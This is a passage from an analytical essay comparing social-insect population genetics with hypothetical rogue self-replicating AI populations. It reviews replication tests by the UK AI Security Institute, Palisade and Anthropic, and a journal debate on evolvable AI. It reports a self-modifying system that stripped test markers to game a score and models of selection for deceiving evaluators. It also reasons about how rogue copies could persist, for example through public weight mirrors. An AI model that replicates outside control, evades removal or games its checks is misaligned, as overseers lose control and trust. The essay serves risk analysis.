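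Low Ne should weaken selection on genes throughout the genome. If worker sterility were the cause instead, the effect should be concentrated in genes that are active mainly in workers. Ewart and colleagues had caste data for 311 of their genes. Genes that were more active in one caste did not show weaker selection significantly more often than the full set, which favours low Ne as the main explanation. The researchers couldn't rule out other causes for some genes, because 107 showed weaker selection in all three termites, more than expected by chance.

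Three related species are a small sample. Roux and colleagues compared six termites with 60 other insects, mostly cockroaches, and found an average dN/dS of 0.107 in the termites and 0.068 in the rest. The two groups' values did not overlap.

Roux and colleagues then compared 68 termite species. The ratio was higher in species with large nests and complex societies. It was also higher where workers are permanently sterile than where they can still become breeders, as latent sources could in an AI population. But species with sterile workers tend to be closely related, so they provide fewer independent observations than there are species. Roux and colleagues also cite a study of ants that did not find the same effect of worker reproduction.

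### Bees that break the pattern

The evidence from ants, bees and wasps is less clear. *Relaxation of purifying selection suggests low effective population size in eusocial Hymenoptera* (Weyna and Romiguier, 2021) analysed about 3,200 genes in 169 species, ten of which live in colonies with workers. In the social lineages, 54% of genes showed weaker selection and 6% showed stronger selection. A stricter statistical correction reduced the 54% to 23%. The average dN/dS was 0.107 in ants and 0.103 in social wasps, compared with 0.095 across all species.

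Bees had the highest average, 0.119, whether or not they lived in colonies. Social life explained almost none of the variation between species when bees were included, and about 4% when they were excluded, a result that was only just statistically significant. Weyna and Romiguier suggest that collecting pollen takes so much effort that a female can raise few young, which would keep Ne low even in solitary bees.

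Ne can be far below the head count even in a species without workers, such as the solitary alkali bee. *Draft Genome Assembly and Population Genetics of an Agricultural Pollinator* studied these bees in a valley in Washington State where about 17 million females nest. Its median estimate of their Ne over the past 2,000 years is about 12,600, with a range from 3,000 to 4 million. The population seems to have declined over a long period when ice-age floods covered much of the state.

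Low Ne may also have come before colonies. The termites' closest living relative is the cockroach *Cryptocercus*, which has no workers but whose young are cared for by both parents. Roux and colleagues found that its dN/dS, 0.091, lies between those of termites and most other cockroaches. Animals that invest heavily in a few young tend to have a low Ne, and they may be more likely to evolve colonies. Some of the difference in Ne between social and solitary species could therefore predate the reproductive division of labour.

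### Generation time, body size and a contrary result

Snapping shrimps of the genus *Synalpheus* provide a test outside the insects, because colonies with few breeders have evolved several times among closely related species. *Eusociality Shapes Convergent Patterns of Molecular Evolution across Mitochondrial Genomes* (Chak, Baeza and Barden, 2020) compared 13 genes in four social and four non-social species. Selection was weaker in the social species, with a k of 0.88 for all the genes together.

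The shrimps' dN/dS rose mainly because silent mutations had accumulated more slowly, while protein-changing mutations had not accumulated significantly faster. Chak and colleagues attribute the slower silent rate to longer generations, which leave fewer rounds of reproduction for mutations to arise in. Longer generations should slow both kinds of mutation, so a steady rate of protein change could still mean weaker selection, but the evidence is indirect.

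The termite result is harder to explain this way. Termite generations last five to ten years, compared with less than one year for most cockroaches. Longer generations should slow the accumulation of mutations, and silent mutations have accumulated more slowly in termites, but protein-changing mutations have accumulated faster.

Body size is another possible confounder. Large mammals and birds tend to have small populations and a high dN/dS, so if social insects were larger than solitary ones, size could explain the difference. But neither Roux and colleagues nor Weyna and Romiguier found a link between body size and dN/dS in the insects they studied.

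Shokri Bousjein, Tierney and colleagues (2022), in *Does effective population size affect rates of molecular evolution*, found no significant effect of low Ne on selection when they compared two kinds of parasitic bee with their hosts. The parasites, of the genus *Inquilina*, live in the nests of related *Exoneura* bees and depend on them to raise their young. They rarely occupy more than 5% of nests, and counts of breeding females suggest that their Ne is at least ten times lower than their hosts'. The two groups have similar body sizes and generation times, so neither should distort the comparison. With all the genes combined, the estimate for parasites leaned towards stronger selection (k = 1.89), though chance could explain it.

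This was a small test, with two pairs of species and 11 mitochondrial genes that are inherited together. It also measured only the ratio between the hosts' and parasites' Ne, not the size of either. A tenfold drop in Ne need not weaken selection noticeably if the population started out large. If the hosts' Ne were ten million and the parasites' one million, only mutations that change reproductive success by between one part in ten million and one part in a million would behave differently. A fall from 1,000 to 100 would affect mutations that change it by between 0.1% and 1%.

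### How selection acts on sterile workers

Sterile workers evolve through the success of their colony, a process biologists call indirect selection. For example, a genetic variant that makes a queen's daughters better foragers can spread because the extra food lets the colony raise more young queens and males, some of which carry the variant.

Indirect selection on a gene variant is weaker when workers also help animals that lack it. If only one of a nest's ten queens carries a variant that makes workers gather more food, the extra food also feeds the offspring of the other nine. Theory therefore predicts that genes used mainly by workers adapt more slowly than genes used by breeders, especially where nestmates are distantly related.

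Warner, Mikheyev and Linksvayer (2017), in *Genomic Signature of Kin Selection in an Ant with Obligately Sterile Workers*, tested this in the pharaoh ant, which has many queens per colony and workers with no reproductive organs. They identified genes more active in workers and genes more active in queens and males. They then used the genomes of 22 pharaoh ants and one ant of a related species to estimate the share of past protein changes that had spread because they were useful. The share was 15% for the worker genes (95% confidence interval 9 to 21%) and 31% for the queen and male genes (26 to 38%).

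The difference might have another cause, since no one has measured whether worker traits matter as much to a colony's success as queen traits do. Results from other species are mixed. *Insects with similar social complexity show convergent patterns of adaptive molecular evolution* reports that genes more active in queens also adapt fastest in bumblebees and paper wasps. But a honeybee study that Warner and colleagues cite found that 90 worker genes had experienced stronger selection than 79 queen genes. Sterility may slow the adaptation of workers, but it doesn't prevent it.

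### Honeybee workers that lay eggs

Honeybee workers do not mate, but they have ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. They rarely do so while the colony has a queen. The biologists Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher estimated in the 1980s and 1990s that about one worker in 10,000 carries a fully developed egg at any time. Workers lay around 7% of the male eggs, but only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son.

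Other workers eat most of the missing eggs, a behaviour called worker policing. In experiments reported in 1989, Ratnieks and Visscher gave colonies male eggs from both queens and workers. Within a day, the bees had removed nearly all the worker-laid eggs but left many of the queen-laid ones.

Relatedness is one explanation. A worker's relatedness is 0.25 to the queen's sons, 0.375 to a full sister's sons and 0.125 to the sons of a half-sister, which has a different father. If the queen mated with n males that fathered equal numbers of workers, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.125 + 0.25/n. With one father, the average is 0.375, so workers would pass on more of their genes by letting their sisters lay. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males. With ten fathers, the average is 0.15, so workers pass on more of their genes by raising the queen's sons.

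Another explanation for policing is that colonies work less efficiently when many workers lay eggs. This could account for policing in species whose queens mate only once. Single mating may also favour workers that do not lay eggs at all. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* models a gene variant that stops workers from producing males. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* explores the same model under a wider range of assumptions and concludes that single mating generally helps the variant spread.

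Worker reproduction might seem certain to raise Ne, since it adds breeders, but it usually has the opposite effect. *Effective population size in social Hymenoptera with worker-produced males* (1989) gives a formula for the case in which each laying worker has exactly one son that survives and mates. If ψ is the proportion of males that workers produce,

Ne = (3 − ψ)² × F × M / (2F + (2 − ψ)² × M).

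For 100 queens that each mate once, Ne falls from 150 when workers produce no males to 133 when they produce all of them. This happens because a queen's son has no father, while a worker's son inherits some genes from the queen's mate. Worker reproduction therefore passes more of the inheritance through males, which carry only one set of chromosomes. *Effective population size in eusocial Hymenoptera with worker-produced males* (Nomura and Takahashi, 2012) derives a more general formula and also finds that worker reproduction usually lowers Ne. Honeybee workers produce only one male in a thousand, so the change in their case is too small to matter.

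### Counting colonies instead of insects

Biologists who estimate Ne in the field have to avoid counting workers as separate breeders. *Bumble bees exhibit body size clines across an urban gradient* warns that workers can inflate the estimate, because many of those caught at one site may be sisters. It addresses this by using the workers' genes to sort them into families and then estimating the number of colonies.

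The formula gives the same Ne with or without workers, as long as N and V cover the same individuals. With workers included, the clonal version of the region has an N of a million, a V of 10,000 and an Ne of 100. With only the queens, N is 100, V is about 1 and Ne is again 100. If the colony is the unit that reproduces, workers don't belong in the breeding count, just as a person's skin cells don't count towards the human population.

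Workers therefore lower Ne if they use food or space that would otherwise support more breeders, not simply by existing. For example, land that could feed a million solitary insects might feed 100 colonies instead. Similarly, running workers on machines that could have run more source copies would keep Ne low in a rogue AI population.

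## Self-replicating language models: where variation comes from when copying is exact

Effective population size (Ne) describes how chance and selection act on variants that already exist. Animals keep getting new variants because their cells occasionally make mistakes when copying DNA. A computer can copy a file of model weights without any mistakes, so a population of AI copies may have nothing for selection to act on, whatever its Ne.

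In November 2026, Hintze compared five ways in which a language model could reproduce.

| Method | What a descendant inherits | Where variation comes from | Cost of a copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The exact weights | Nowhere | A file copy | Works, but cannot evolve |
| Train a new model from an inherited text | The text | Mistakes in writing out the text | Training a small model | Improves under selection |
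| Copy the weights and alter them at random | The altered weights | The random alterations | A file copy | Dies out, stops varying, or improves slightly |
| Teach a new model from the parent's output | The text and part of the parent's knowledge | Mistakes in writing | Days of computing | Passes on the text well and the knowledge poorly |
| Copy the weights and train the copy further | The weights and a collection of training text | Changes to the collection | One round of training | Not tested |

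### Mistakes in an inherited text

Hintze's simplest evolving replicator was a tiny model with about 1.2 million weights. Its genome was a text that served both as instructions for building and training a new model and as the training data from which the new model learned to write out the text for the next generation. John von Neumann had worked out long before that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself that it can both follow and copy. The mutations were mistakes a model made when writing out its genome.

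Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring from each parent. The three samples contained 14, 15 and 14 exact copies. The other 17 offspring all carried mistakes that stopped them from reproducing, because almost any change to the text broke it, so none of this variation could be passed on. Hintze then added a passage that the models copied but never ran. One harmless mistake in it appeared in all 20 of the mutant's offspring and in all 20 offspring of one of those, which shows that a mutation can be inherited if it doesn't prevent reproduction.

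To see whether selection could improve a replicator, Hintze started again with a deliberately poor one. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies, and its text encoded the training settings so that small mistakes could change them slightly. A population of 100 such models competed, each with the same computing budget for training itself and making offspring. The population nearly died out at first, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of the first three generations after the founders. By generation 16, exact copies made up 92% of offspring. All 88 working models descended from the ancestor through the same two mutations, one that enlarged the model and one that made it learn faster.

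Selection had made copying more accurate, and accurate copying left fewer new variants for later generations.

In an earlier trial, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to copy themselves instead of by how many working offspring they left. A variant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce and, unlike sterile worker ants, didn't help relatives reproduce. The population was extinct one generation later.

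### How a population turns its mutations off

A model can also skip the training and pass on its weights directly. To create variation for selection to act on, Hintze had each parent change a few of the weights at random as it copied them. The models carried rules for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and models with better rules left more offspring.

Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor handled 50% of the blocks correctly, and its descendants averaged only 57 to 60%. At the highest rate, most populations died out because damaging mutations built up faster than selection could remove them. Twelve survived after a mutation disabled the step that altered the weights, which made every later copy exact. These exact copiers took over because none of their offspring were damaged.

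Penalising exact copies did not help. When Hintze gave them a fitness of zero, all 80 populations in that trial died out.

Selection favours accurate copying in living things too, but copying never becomes perfect. Once a further gain in accuracy raises fitness by less than about 1/Ne, where Ne is the effective population size, chance matters more than selection. Greater accuracy can also take more time or energy. Software has no such limit, because a single change can reduce its mutation rate to zero, and Hintze concludes that evolution by copying error may therefore end itself.

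In a rogue population, the number of new variants in each generation is roughly the number of new source copies multiplied by the chance that each has a new heritable change. If copying is exact and copying error is the only possible source of variants, that chance is zero, however many workers or breeders there are. A population in which every member copies itself therefore produces no more variants than one divided into protected source copies and expendable workers.

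### Changing one part and leaving the rest alone

Random changes to the weights failed largely because they affected the copying instructions, which made up about 70% of the text each model wrote out, more often than the rules of the game. In another experiment, Hintze confined most of the variation to the rules. Each offspring differed from its parent in about four of 64 entries, and the offspring that played best in each generation became the next parent. The lineage played perfectly after 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* draws the same distinction in von Neumann's scheme, where damage to the copying core leaves a machine unable to reproduce, but changes to an added module can be passed on.

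Anything that was not selected for got worse. Another lineage carried 100 questions with their answers, and after 300 steps 26 of them contained mistakes. In the game-playing lineage, even the part that produced the variation decayed, and by step 97 it could no longer write three of the twelve letters used to code the rules. A population that keeps changing its sources could lose abilities in the same way if nobody tests for them.

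An AI agent's written instructions can vary while its weights stay the same. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents that all used the same model and differed only in their instructions. The agents earned a simulated income by answering arithmetic problems. When one went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, with instructions the model had rewritten from those of a successful agent.

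When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds. When longer answers cost more money, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, even though right and wrong answers earned the same. Agents that wrote less also calculated worse, so selection for short answers reduced accuracy. Nobody told the agents the rules or their results, so they could not have chosen their answers to suit the rules. Accuracy also rose from 38% to 67% when the researchers replaced agents at random, so some of the gain in the first case may have come from the rewriting itself, but the rise under random replacement was not statistically significant.

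Descent also narrowed quickly in the experiment. In eight of the ten runs that penalized length, all 20 final agents descended from one founder. So a population whose weights never change can still evolve through its instructions, and the effective population size (Ne) of those instructions can be very low.

Training a capable model from scratch in every generation is much harder. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest ready-made language models, teach a new model from its own output. After two days on a data-centre processor, or three on a consumer graphics card, the new model had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Training a population of 100 better-taught offspring would take about four and a half years on one consumer card. Hintze thinks tiny models could already evolve cheaply to do narrow tasks, but that large ones are not on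 course to do so.

### Source copies that design their own variants

Source copies could avoid the problem by designing changes, testing them and keeping the ones that work. Workers could try different instructions and report which ones worked, and a source could build those into every later copy. Some malware operators have produced variants on a central server, and in experiments AI instances have left notes for their successors. In animals, Weismann's barrier stops changes in body cells from passing to eggs and sperm, but nothing comparable stops workers from reporting to a source.

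Lo and Zhao calculate how much difference this could make. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and in each generation only one of them, which nobody can predict, leads to offspring. A lineage whose members all choose the same action eventually dies out, so the best strategy is to divide members in proportion to each action's chance of success. The environment then changes, raising the first action's chance from 40% to 60%. At that point, one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already divides its members 60/40, and the rest belong to lineages that divide them 40/60.

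The table shows how many generations the population needs on average to eliminate 99% of the loss in growth that the change caused.

| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection among existing lineages | 145 |
| Selection plus inherited learning | 22 |
| The same, plus one designed variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, with two variants | 4.9 |
| The same, with five variants | 4.1 |
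| The same, with ten variants | 3.9 |

The gains shrink quickly because of how the model treats search. If d is the distance between a lineage's behaviour and the best behaviour, then in the next generation

new d = d × (1 − λ) × (1 − ρU).

Here λ is the share of the distance that learning closes, and ρ is the largest share that one variant could close. Each variant gets a random quality score between 0 and 1, and U is the highest of these scores. Adding variants tends to raise U, but it cannot exceed 1. With the values used for the table, λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, at least 45% of the distance remains after each generation. Even with an unlimited number of variants, the process would take at least three generations.

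In this calculation, ten source copies that test ten variants per generation would fall less than one generation behind a population that tests a million, so the number of breeders hardly matters. But the model generously assumes that every variant moves in the right direction and that an outside evaluator always picks the best one. A rogue population would have to rely on its workers' reports instead of that evaluator.

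Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, makes neither assumption. Harris represents possible AI programs as a branching tree in which each program designs its successors and no design ever recurs. A program's fitness is the amount of computing that humans give to its descendants. A program may design a successor worse than itself, and average fitness can fall to zero.

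In this model, a program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the size of a program's lineage after s generations, starting from one copy, the exponent is the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as s grows. It is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation, so a lineage that keeps doubling has an exponent of 2. A mediocre program that designs good successors will eventually have more descendants than an excellent one that designs poor successors. In a population with few sources, skill at designing the next source could therefore matter more than skill at the work.

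Harris then assumes that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which from then on makes only exact copies of itself. If fitness has an upper limit, the population's average fitness then approaches the highest level any program in the tree can reach. Exact copying ended evolution in Hintze's frozen populations because every program came to copy itself exactly. In Harris's model, locked programs preserve past gains while other programs continue to vary. A rogue population could get the same protection by storing a file of its best source so far.

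This guarantee is weaker in small populations, because Harris's equations track shares of a population and don't include chance. If ten sources each design one successor, and each successor has a 5% chance of being locked, about 60% of generations will contain no new locked copy. A good design could disappear before anyone preserved it, unless the sources deliberately stored their best designs. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, so it doesn't cover workers' reports.

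### Domesticated or feral?

Between April and July 2026, researchers debated in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, how dangerous evolving AI would be. The debate began with *Evolvable AI*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry used that term for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments.

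The main concern in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* is that control over reproduction has to be perfect, because imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that enable escape, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Livestock breeders made animals easier to handle, but AI developers select for intelligence, which makes systems harder to control. Harm doesn't require high intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any. The same source also predicts that AI will evolve faster than organisms because it can inherit acquired traits and improve by design. A language model might work out which functions it lacks and find code that provides them, which the technology site Stuff compares to the transfer of genes between unrelated organisms.

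Boudry replied that today's AI is domesticated. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses human control of reproduction as the test of domestication. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry argues that evolution need not produce selfish systems, because the outcome depends on what selection rewards and who controls reproduction; breeders, for example, can select for docility.

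That argument came from earlier work with the philosopher Simon Friederich. They held that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more, so even ruthless competition between companies might not favour selfish AI. But in *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) also accepted that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision.

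In their reply, Müller and colleagues argued that even controlled breeding can go wrong. People will increasingly have to judge complex systems by their behaviour alone, and such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. AI systems could gain leverage over people by deceiving them, then use it to reproduce with heritable variation, which could start an ecosystem scenario. Because society could collapse as a result, they want regulators to act on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible.

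Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that dog breeders also selected on appearance and behaviour for millennia without understanding genetics. This doesn't fully answer the point about rare failures, because one badly bred dog cannot endanger a whole society. His answer on deception is stronger. A moth's deceptive wing pattern exists because it helped the moth's ancestors reproduce, whereas a deployed model's propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He also objects that precaution ignores the benefits people forgo, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

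A rogue population would be feral by Boudry's test, unlike current AI as he describes it, because its copies would reproduce outside human control. Their spread might well depend on deceiving the people trying to remove them. The two sides disagree less about this case than their exchange suggests.

They would still expect different things from a population with few source copies. Boudry thinks blind selection could produce selfish drives after millions of rounds of reproduction. Ten sources that seldom replaced one another would take a very long time to reach that number. The workers might not evolve selfishness at all, because the sources would choose which kinds of worker to make, as a breeder does. This extends the idea of domestication to nonhuman breeders, which Boudry and Friederich's emphasis on foresight seems to allow. But nobody would be breeding the sources, and if they competed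 with one another they would be feral, like wild animals.

Müller and colleagues' argument is less reassuring. Design and inherited experience don't need millions of generations to produce change, so ten sources could change quickly. The market experiment partly supports this, since selection changed behaviour sharply in 25 rounds. But the behaviour that changed was careless arithmetic, which is very different from a drive for self-preservation.

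The warning about imperfect control depends on how much the sources differ. Suppose a defender removes nine of ten sources. If all ten were identical, the last one survived by chance, and its copies will be no harder to remove. If they differed, it may have survived because it was harder to find, and every later copy will inherit whatever made it so.

Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers the whole system around a model. Such an assessment would suit a population like this one, in which the weights could stay the same while the instructions changed.

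### What a small core still loses

Designed variation makes up for much of a low effective population size (Ne), but the number of independent attempts still matters when a problem has no obvious direction for improvement. Suppose each line of search has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a useful redesign per generation. Ten lines would have about a 1% chance of finding at least one in a generation, and a thousand lines would have about a 63% chance.

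Ten sources can pursue more than ten lines of search if their workers explore for them. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, in which about 10,000 agents worked at once on different approaches, shared intermediate findings, and reached the solution in about 88 hours. A small core with many workers could search in a similar way. But a mathematical proof is unusually easy to judge, and software checked this one. A report that some new behaviour worked in the outside world is much harder to check, and the few sources would have to decide which reports to believe.

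More search makes things worse if the evaluator measures the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao describe how a lineage can then improve its score steadily while settling on the wrong behaviour, which extra variants only help it reach sooner. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that rewrites its own code. One of its descendants got a perfect score on a test meant to detect made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on.

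In a related result, Harris finds that if reproduction increases with the sum of real ability and skill at deceiving the human evaluators, evolution under locking pushes both to their maximum. The same could happen inside a rogue population if its sources kept whichever variants produced the most favourable reports. Variants that exaggerated their success would spread along with those that succeeded.

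In Lo and Zhao's model, a population with a bad evaluator can recover if a separate lineage has kept the right behaviour, because that lineage slowly outgrows the one improving towards the wrong target. Recovery is slower when the error is smaller. If the best division of the population is 60% and the evaluator's target is 55%, their formula gives a long-run recovery about 16 times slower than ordinary selection in the earlier example. Without a separate lineage, the population never recovers. Ten sources that all adopt the same redesign would have no such lineage unless they had stored an older version and had some reason to go back to it.

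Having more source copies would not necessarily prevent them from all making the same mistake. A thousand copies with the same weights and instructions are likely to misread a report in the same way, while ten source copies built on different models might not.

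## AI replication tests of 2025 and 2026: which copies can make further copies

When an AI model installs a model on a new machine, it may install a duplicate of itself or a much smaller model. The installed model may run without being able to repeat the process. Researchers usually report how often the installation worked, but a new copy could serve as a source copy only if it can make another. Otherwise, it could serve only as a worker.

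In 2024, before these tests, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a "rogue replication" threat model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as treating autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. Anthropic's safety policy originally included autonomous replication among the capability thresholds that would trigger stronger safeguards. A 2024 revision reduced it to a checkpoint, and a 2026 revision dropped it from those thresholds. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

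*RepliBench*, a 2025 study by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, tested the abilities needed for replication separately, in four areas: acquiring resources, obtaining a model's weights, installing copies on other computers and keeping them running there. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. The institute reported that models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and keep them running. An agent with these strengths and weaknesses could be a useful worker, since it could find machines for a source copy to use, but it would be a poor source itself. The institute cautioned that a model could pass every separate task and still fail at the whole sequence.

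### Palisade's chain of full copies

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence by telling each model to break into a test server and install a complete AI agent there, including the weights, the software to run them and the harness. The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, installed copies of themselves. Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and could not transfer their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model.

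| Model doing the copying | Model installed | Successful runs, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |

A run counted as successful if the new model answered requests, even if it could not copy itself again. The researchers tested further copying separately by starting copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from the machines that earlier runs had set up and giving them new targets. The success rate fell from 19% to 9% for the second link in the chain and 6% for the third. Copying errors are an unlikely explanation because the weights were the same throughout. Each link also had a different target, and the later targets may have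 been harder.

In those runs the researchers launched each new attempt themselves. In another version, the agent launched its own successor, and it produced a working copy in two of 32 runs with the same model. The researchers also gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and its successors copied themselves to machines in Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy could still continue.

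Every copy in that chain was a potential source. If someone had switched off the Canadian machine after the first transfer, the American copy could have kept copying itself. This is the all-copying arrangement, in which a defender has to disable every copy.

These success rates might not sustain a population, though. A population grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one working copy before someone removes it. A copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself at a 6% success rate, and about three at 33%. Rates outside the tests would probably be lower, because each test server had one easy weakness and no other defences. Palisade also supplied a reachable target at every step, and in the intercontinental test each target already had a data-centre processor powerful enough to run the model.

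Claude Opus 4.6 was the most successful at copying models in the test, but it installed Qwen models, not copies of itself. Those Qwen models could attempt the same process with a much lower success rate, so they resemble latent sources. A population that lost access to Opus would multiply more slowly but might not stop multiplying.

Some agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded the Qwen weights from the public repository Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. If a population did this, its weights would be stored on a site it didn't run, so they would survive the removal of all its members. Anyone with the right software and instructions could then restart the population. Hugging Face could withdraw the file, but that would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

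### Anthropic's large model and its small installations

Anthropic's report of 12 October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describes a test of a more unequal arrangement, in which GLM-5.2 directed the installation of much smaller models from a separate server. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent GLM-5.2 controlled reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

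One large model set up eight small models that could not replace it. This resembles a source copy making workers, except that the small models inherited nothing from the large one. Only the agent's own files spread with it, and they were of little use without the server.

The devices had no password or other protection on the connection the agent used. Anthropic therefore called the result an upper bound on real-world success, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Anthropic's researchers also wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

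The smaller models had some of the skills. Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, including Apple computers, a gaming PC and data-centre processors, but it made mistakes when it had to put all the steps together. According to Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026), Anthropic let it ask a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, for advice, but this did not help because Qwen did not know what to ask. In this test, the capable model had to direct the work rather than just advise.

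Notes left by earlier instances helped more, although the generations that inherited them varied between 61% and 84% in their success at installing a model. Qwen3.5-9B could not complete the full replication sequence on its own, so the notes probably passed between instances that the researchers had started, rather than from instances to copies they had made themselves.

### Days to make a copy

Anthropic also ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a 26-billion-parameter model, on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Each box held two of the model's layers, so the 15 boxes together ran one copy. It produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word).

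Anthropic estimated that, at the speeds measured on these machines, setting up a model on a new host would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma. Conventional malware can do its work within seconds of reaching a machine. Tom's Hardware calculates that one agent would need about 6,300 years to infect two million devices, even at 28 hours each.

How long that would take depends on which copies reproduce. Ten sources working at that speed would need 630 years. If every new copy also made copies, the population would double every 28 hours and pass two million in about 25 days. That assumes every attempt succeeds and nobody removes any copies, but it shows how much growth a slowly replicating population would lose if only a few members made copies.

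### Agents that depend on a provider's model

An agent that sends its requests to a company's model, such as OpenClaw, can reproduce without moving any weights. It only has to copy a small set of text files and get an open-source program running somewhere else. The forum post *personality self replicators* does not consider replicating agents like this a likely existential threat. It compares the harm they might do to that of computer viruses, and warns that evolution could quickly make the problem worse once they exist.

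Each of these agents could be a source of new text files, so their effective population size (Ne) could be close to the number of agents. Yet they might all depend on one company's model, and the company could change all of them at once by updating it. The company would not be a source copy, because it would not make the agents. A source copy passes its changes only to the copies it makes afterwards.

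The provider could also stop the agents without finding the machines they run on, by refusing their requests, but it would first have to tell them apart from legitimate customers. Agents that could also use another company's model, or one with public weights, would survive the loss of a single provider, so the dependence is a weakness only while they have few alternatives. GLM-5.2 had the same role in Anthropic's test.

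### Is there a central point to shut off?

Anthropic said a replicator running on household devices would be hard to stop because there would be "no centralized point to shut off", as quoted in The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Anthropic was describing a small model that can do everything itself, which it expects but has not demonstrated. The system that spread across Anthropic's test network did have a central point, the server running GLM-5.2. Palisade's copies fit the description better, although they needed data-centre processors.

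In Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, the computer scientist Zhengxiong Li said there might be no single place to shut down such a worm if it did not depend on a central service. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap TVs did not amount to a security crisis, and saw a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in the post. Infobae points out that Anthropic sells closed models and gains if people see open weights as the danger, but adds that this does not make the experiment false.

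Jessica Ji of Georgetown University was unsure how likely autonomous spread was, but thought it worth considering after several months of incidents involving rogue AI. In the Engadget article *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) judged the threat less novel than it seems. Martin and Ji questioned how serious or likely the threat is, but neither identified a central point that Anthropic had missed. Their criticism therefore does not undermine the claim about structure, though that claim applies only to a replicator that does not yet exist.

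Defenders can eliminate a population even if it has no central point, by removing copies faster than they multiply. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, Anthropic cites the Mirai botnet, where internet providers that quarantined infected customers cleared 92% of infections in 14 days. At a steady removal rate, the average infection would last about 133 hours, or five and a half days. A copy that fitted on one device and took 28 to 51 hours to make another could make between two and five in that time, so the population would still grow.

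A copy spread over 15 boxes is much more fragile because losing any one box stops it, unless a spare holds the same layers. At the same rate of removal, it would last about nine hours on average, while Gemma needs 71 hours to set up another copy. Splitting a model across cheap devices makes it harder to sustain, despite the lack of a central point. The traffic between the devices would also make them easy to detect, according to Tom's Hardware.

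### Would hardware favour a few large sources?

At present, the models that replicate reliably are too big for cheap devices, and the models that fit are not reliable enough. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so just loading it would fill the memory of at least 250 of Anthropic's TV boxes. Saxton ran into the same limit at home on a small computer with 4 GB of memory. A one-billion-parameter model ran well at 13 tokens a second, but when asked to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of devices, it tried instead of refusing. A four-billion-parameter version needed more memory than the computer had free.

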